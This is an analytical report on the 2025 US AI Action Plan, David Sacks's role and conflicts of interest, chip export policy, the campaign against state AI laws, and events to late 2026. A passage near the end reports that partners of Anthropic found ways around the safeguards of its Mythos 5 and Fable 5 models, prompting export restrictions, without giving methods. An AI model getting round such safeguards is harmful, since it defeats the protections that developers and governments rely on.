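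More specific criticism came on launch day, when Hendrix (2025) recorded *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, a discussion with three of the plan's opponents. One was Ryan Gerety, director of the Athena Coalition, who works with communities where companies want to build data centres. She said that a data centre could use as much electricity as a city, employ perhaps 20 people once it was running, and often receive tax breaks. A state with enough control could demand that the company pay for grid upgrades and renewable power, but she thought faster permitting would take away some of that bargaining power. She acknowledged that local officials often had good reasons to approve data centres, because they badly needed the tax revenue and construction jobs.

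The panel spoke before the White House had released the orders, and some of its fears were overstated. The data centre order speeds up federal permits but does not take over local zoning. Sarah Myers West, Kak's co-director, worried that states with strict AI laws might lose funding unrelated to AI, but the plan refers to AI-related funding. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favours light regulation, told Frazier's panel that he found the plan's passage on state funding "pretty soft" and would have liked it stronger.

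Policies that help the industry may also help the public, and some of the plan's recommendations are meant for people outside the industry. Stanford HAI saw the training and apprenticeship measures as a serious acknowledgement of how AI would affect the labour market. But it also found no clear federal commitment to protect people from AI-enabled fraud, discrimination, privacy violations or child sexual exploitation. The coalition was right about that gap. Sacks's promise to prevent misuse comes closest to addressing it, but the plan treats misuse mostly as a national security issue.

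### Goals without means

Stanford HAI counted 103 recommended actions in the plan. About a third had no lead agency, none had a timeline, and it was unclear whether any would get new money. Fist thought a recommendation was very unlikely to be carried out unless an executive order gave an agency a mandatory task with a deadline. Frazier added that agencies were already short of staff.

Ball's answer, published in Hyperdimensional on the day of the launch, was that the drafters had asked what the government could do with "the tools we have in front of us now". CSET partly agreed. It described the plan as limited to near-term actions within the government's existing powers, but did not think this was necessarily a fault. The three orders also made some of the recommendations mandatory immediately.

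This is a good answer on money, which only Congress can appropriate, but a poor one on lead agencies and dates, which the White House could have set without new funding. The more likely explanation is how Ball got the text approved. Agencies cleared it quickly because it did not require them to do anything, and they would have had more to dispute if every action had come with a deadline or a lead agency.

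CSET also noted that the plan left out renewable energy and immigration. Google and many others had told OSTP that America needed foreign talent to stay ahead, but high-skilled immigration divides Trump's supporters. The issue still came up at the summit. Jason Calacanis, another of the podcast's hosts, recalled debating it with Vance, who had asked why Microsoft was laying off 9,000 people while applying for more visas for skilled foreign workers.

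### What the plan asked of AI developers

Anthropic praised the plan but complained that it required too little of companies like itself. It wanted a single national standard under which developers of the most capable models would report publicly on their safety tests and on what their models can do. It shared the administration's worry about a patchwork of state laws, but opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government did not act.

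Anthropic pointed out that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks, and took this as proof that safeguards and innovation could coexist. An opponent of regulation could use the same fact to argue that a law is unnecessary, but a company can drop a voluntary policy when a competitor gets ahead, and the vigorous competition Sacks celebrated in August makes this more tempting. Anthropic also had an interest in such a law, because a rule that matched its existing practice would have cost it less than it would have cost developers without such a policy.

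The White House included an excerpt from Anthropic's response in its collection of endorsements but cut most of the company's criticism of the plan. It left out the request for transparency rules and the objection to chip sales to China, and kept only a closing reference to catastrophic risks and "strong export controls".

### The H20 chip

Chip sales to China were the most awkward part of the launch. The plan calls denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security, but a week before its release, Nvidia and AMD had announced that the administration would let them sell some advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's was the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market.

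The Times reported that Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made the case for this to Trump in the Oval Office, and that Trump agreed before the meeting ended. Sacks argued, according to four people familiar with the discussions, that the ban helped China by sending Nvidia's customers to its Chinese rival Huawei. He had applied similar thinking in May, when he struck a deal to send 500,000 American chips to the United Arab Emirates, though some White House officials feared that China would get access to them. Hoffman said that Sacks had consulted many people besides Huang and wanted "the entire American tech stack to win".

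Anthropic argued against selling the H20 to China. The newest models give better answers when they do more computing on each question, and the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory limits how much they can do. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed, and Huawei was struggling to produce enough of its own chips. The H20 would therefore fill a gap that Chinese chipmakers could not. Anthropic also argued that buying American chips would not persuade the Chinese government to give up on making its own.

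The two sides disagree about what was holding Huawei back. If it was a shortage of customers, the ban helped Huawei, but if Huawei could already sell every chip it made, lifting the ban gave China more chips, at least for the time being. Anthropic's case is stronger in the short run because its evidence on production came from testimony by Trump's own commerce secretary and one of his under secretaries. Sacks's argument is stronger over several years, because Huawei could use revenue from sales Nvidia lost to build new factories.

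The plan does not specify which chips to restrict, so the H20 decision does not strictly contradict it, but the decision undercuts the plan's stated reason for having controls.

### Sacks's investments

The Times published its investigation on November 30. Its reporters used Sacks's public filings to count 708 technology investments that he held directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI.

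A criminal statute bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. Sacks received two in March 2025, one for AI and one for cryptocurrency. Both described his remaining interests as "not so substantial" as to influence his work. *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings by then. They were also selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. The White House said that he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict.

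The gap between the "over 99%" figure and the 449 remaining stakes comes partly from disagreement about what an AI company is. The AI waiver listed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and classed the rest as software or hardware makers, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The Times counted any company that promoted AI products or services, a broad test because a company can advertise an AI feature without depending on it. Even according to the waiver, many of the software companies would probably use AI in their main business in future.

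Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In its statement *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called on him to resign. Sacks denied any conflict, saying that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He hired a law firm that specialises in defamation while The Times was still reporting the story, and called the published article a "nothing burger", according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025). The Times stood by its reporting.

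The investigation established that Sacks kept many investments that a growing AI industry could make more valuable, but not that they changed the plan. Its main example was the plan's support for making autonomous drones in America, because Sacks had stakes in Anduril and two other companies that make drones and other military products. In September, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract, but it was for night-vision goggles, and the company said its relationship with the Army predated the plan. Hoffman called military AI an "obvious idea" to include. No witness or draft connects Sacks to the passage on drones.

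His investments and policies would also tend to match if he were entirely sincere, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy will both invest in AI companies and want the government to help them. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore apply without proof that money changed a decision. Such proof is rarely available, and it would be especially hard to find here. Sacks's filings omit the value of the stakes he kept and the dates he sold the others, so outsiders cannot work out how much he stood to gain from the plan.

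## What became of the plan and of Sacks's role, to December 2026

Federal agencies acted on most of the plan's recommendations within 13 months, mainly by publishing guidance, asking for comments and inviting bids. Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. Soon afterwards, a new model from Anthropic led the government to intervene in the AI industry in ways the plan had not proposed. Sacks defended some of these interventions but opposed most further regulation.

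### The Wilson Center's audit

The most thorough public count of the plan's progress is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank chartered by Congress. The centre counted only progress it could verify from public evidence up to August 27, 2026. It judged that the administration had completed 7 of 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and was working on 9. It could not verify progress on the other 33.

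"Completed" here means only that an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as a guidance document or a new way for agencies to buy software. The count also treats all recommendations equally, so one about a hackathon has the same weight as one about the electricity grid. Some of the 33 may be under way out of public view, though. The total of 61 completed or partly completed recommendations is good evidence that agencies took the plan seriously, but weak evidence that it changed much outside government.

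The White House had counted "over 90" actions, and GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a trade publication's review of the first year, still used that figure. The Wilson Center doesn't explain the difference. Stanford HAI had also counted 103, which is consistent with "over 90". The White House probably rounded down or grouped some related items.

### What the agencies delivered

As the plan had recommended, OSTP asked the public in September 2025 which federal rules held AI back. The Wilson Center credits the request but names no rule that an agency repealed as a result. Most of the other activity it lists under deregulation is the campaign against state AI laws.

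The government has done more to get its own staff using AI. Its purchasing agency set up USAi, where agencies can try AI models for free. The Pentagon launched a similar service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and by the following June it had more than 1.5 million users, according to GovCIO. This is one of the few results counted in people rather than documents, though it doesn't measure whether their work improved. Congress's auditors found that four agencies, including the purchasing agency, were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they bought.

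Under the data centre order, an expansion in Richmond by the developer QTS became the first data centre project to enter FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits for large projects. A technology campus in Ohio followed. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for a first round of development, though this can't be credited entirely to the plan, because the department had identified 16 candidates in April 2025, before the plan came out. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the department's nuclear security agency has chosen a company to negotiate a lease with. The department also offered about $1.9 billion for grid transmission upgrades, and federal energy regulators ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres.

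The Wilson Center found no completed data centre, new power supply or shorter waiting time that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed the difficulty of building in America rather than the administration. That explanation is fair for power lines and data centres, which take years to build. It is less convincing for permits, because the order was supposed to shorten permit delays, and this should be among its first visible effects.

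Results for open-weight models are mixed. The plan was meant to help them mainly by making computing cheaper to access, and the National AI Research Resource has now supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. But the government has not created the spot or forward market in computing that the plan recommended. Nvidia and six financial institutions announced private financing platforms in August 2026. Those agreements were not final, and they are intended to attract investors to AI infrastructure, which may do little for small research groups.

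As the plan asked, CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to assess the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not tell whether any agency had used the findings to make a decision.

The plan's firmest safety proposal, stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, has made almost no public progress. The centre found no new government-wide rule and no system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Under a 2024 framework that still applies, suppliers attest that they follow screening practices.

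### Exports and chip controls

The Commerce Department launched the export programme in October 2025. On July 6, 2026, the International Trade Administration (2026), which runs it for the department, announced that consortia had submitted 78 applications. By the audit's cutoff in late August, Commerce had not publicly named any priority package. Two federal lenders had prepared to finance exports, but the Wilson Center found no commitment tied to a selected package.

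Commerce made the first designations on November 16, naming 33 consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that American commercial diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that chosen packages get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current name for AI.) A designation therefore helps a consortium find customers but does not mean that anyone has bought anything.

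Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The Salesforce package illustrates the problem because the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it will be hard to tell which future sales result from the programme. On November 30, Commerce also opened a second phase, in which companies can apply for help with individual deals without offering the full stack. That may well be more practical, but it gives up the single package that Kratsios had presented as the point of the idea.

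In November the government also tightened its controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if they file certain reports. The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act.

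Later that month Commerce agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The plan had called for both wide sales to partners and tougher action against diversion. The Qatar deal resembles the one Sacks struck with the United Arab Emirates in 2025, while the new licences are closer to the kind of control he had argued against.

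### The campaign against state AI laws

The plan had asked agencies only to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded some grants. Trump went much further on December 11, 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to bar states with such laws from some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Agencies would also study whether they could withhold other grants unless a state agreed not to pass such a law, or not to enforce one while receiving the money.

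The order also involved two independent regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. The FCC would consider setting a national reporting standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. The FTC would explain when federal law against deception overrides a state law that makes models alter truthful answers. The order's example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which, according to the order, might force models to produce false results.

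Five months earlier the Senate had rejected a moratorium tied to broadband money, so the administration used the order to try to get some of the same result without Congress. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade courts that a law was invalid, or persuade states that the grants were worth more to them than the law.

Sacks's role is much clearer in this order than in the plan. The three orders of July 2025 had given his office nothing to do, but six sections of this one name it. The task force, the Commerce Department, the grant-making agencies and both regulators all had to consult him, and he and Kratsios had to write a proposal for a federal law. It is less certain whether he drafted the order. An NPR report carried by Alabama Public Radio (2025) called it an order "he helped write" but gave no source. This is plausible, since so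 much of the order involves his office and he discussed it on television the next day in Bloomberg's *White House AI Czar Sacks on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025).

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The order required the task force to consult Sacks "from time to time", which makes him an adviser but doesn't connect him with any particular case.

The proposed law appeared on March 20 as *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It covers seven policy areas. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) traces it to the assignment that the December order gave Sacks and Kratsios. As with the plan, this proves that Sacks shared responsibility for the text, but not that he wrote it.

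The framework calls for Congress to set a national AI standard that would preempt some state laws. States would keep their powers over child protection, zoning, public services and their own purchases of AI. The framework also proposes measures to protect children, prevent censorship and deal with the effects of data centres on nearby communities. The measures on censorship and data centres take some account of the plan's critics as well as its supporters. Sacks said on March 26 that Congress could pass a bipartisan law within months and that many Democrats wanted a single national framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). Five months later, the Wilson Center still described the framework as a request to Congress.

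### Sacks leaves his post

In the same television interview, Sacks said he was stepping down as AI czar because his time as a special government employee had run out, Reuters reported. He had spread his 130 days of service over 14 months, according to The Daily Signal.

Sacks became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In March the White House announced members including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The council can make recommendations on any technology but runs no programmes. Sacks thus lost the right to be consulted that the December order had given his old office, but he kept a formal post and his access to Trump's circle. In September journalists still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

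### Mythos and the turn towards intervention

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's leaders had told the White House in March that the system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions whom the Wilson Center cites.

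By early May the administration was reportedly planning to vet the most advanced models before their release. Dean Ball, who had drafted most of the Action Plan, discussed the vetting plans in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026). The discussion covered why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make vetting compulsory. Ball and Frazier had instead proposed a voluntary scheme in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models.

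On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Six days later Sacks went on Larry Kudlow's television programme and explained a 30-day review period for advanced models, with particular attention to cyber risks, according to a Fox summary. The plan had recommended that CAISI test such models in partnership with their developers, but had not proposed a fixed review period.

The government soon went further with two later models in the same family, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both were already in use when Anthropic's partners reported ways to get round their safeguards. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export restriction on a single firm, and ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Lawfare reported that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours, including American customers. A start-up called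 Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 22, alleging that it had acted unlawfully. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Trump remained publicly hostile to regulation. In a mid-September post, covered by CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, he called fears of a superintelligence that threatened human existence a hoax and promised not to allow a slowdown. On September 29, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Its deadlines for outside auditors fall in December, so at the start of that month nobody could yet judge how demanding the audits would be.

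### Whether Sacks changed his mind

Sacks continued to warn that America could lose the AI race, even as his estimate of its lead over China grew. At Davos in January 2026 he said pessimism could cost America the race, Fortune (2026) reported. On Kudlow's programme in June he warned about overregulation and put the lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A year earlier he had put it at three to six months.

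Sacks also disagreed with Trump in public after leaving the job. In early June he opposed giving the government shares in leading AI companies, an idea Trump had hinted he favoured, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

Sacks supported government intervention on Mythos. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of the June 19 *All-In* episode, his reasons were that Anthropic had extended access to about 50 companies without consulting officials, that one of them, South Korea's SK Telecom, had suspected ties to China, and that Amazon had then found a way around Fable's safeguards. He blamed the government's response on Anthropic's errors of judgement and denied that it was political.

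This fits his July 2025 "nonnegotiable" about preventing misuse, but fits less well with his post that August playing down how much models could do without human help. By June he accepted that a model could be dangerous enough to justify federal action against its developer, but he still did not accept that this called for a standing regulator.

In August he warned on his podcast that voluntary standards and tests before release could become compulsory rules that put open models at a disadvantage. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes him calling such a scheme a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", a reference to the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The September accord shares two features with the scheme he feared, voluntary commitments and outside checks, but it does not yet compel companies to do anything.

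In mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking an official approval process and an antitrust waiver to coordinate a slower pace of development. Sacks told them to slow down on their own. He wrote that their simplest way to avoid superintelligence was to make a pact against building it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He accused them of wanting to "form a cartel" and argued that product liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

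He was probably calling their bluff rather than asking for a slowdown. If other countries will build powerful AI anyway, as he argued in 2025, two companies that paused alone would fall behind. His preference for liability has a more serious weakness, because courts can award damages only after the harm, and a large enough cyberattack could cost more than the developer could pay. His objection to a cartel is consistent with his praise of competition in August 2025.

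On September 14 Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later the Washington Examiner reported that he had suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the latest calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He had already accused donors and campaigners in his November 2025 attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he was now also accusing the heads of leading AI companies.

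### Foresight and departure

A year after the launch, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security seemed prescient, because AI had made large advances in cyber and autonomous capabilities. But they also wrote that the White House had departed from the plan in dealing with security weaknesses, and that this had made markets uncertain.

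The plan recommended testing the best American models for cyber risks, partly to preview the capabilities rivals would later have. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that officials were taking the possibility of rivals gaining them seriously. Credit for foresight should be modest, though, because AI developers and safety researchers had been warning about cyber risks well before July 2025.

The plan didn't cover what officials should do if a test or a customer found something alarming. When that happened, the government used export law, which the plan had discussed mainly as a way to keep chips and chipmaking tools from rivals. The June letter applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, though one aim of the plan was to have those countries build on American AI. A foreign buyer could reasonably have concluded that Washington might cut off access to an American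 model overnight. Chinese open-weight models don't carry that risk, because buyers can run them on their own computers.

The restriction was brief, and the September accord returned to voluntary cooperation, which is closer to the plan. The departure from the plan was therefore partly temporary. It resulted from the plan's lack of binding force, which had made it easier to approve but left the government to improvise when the first emergency came.
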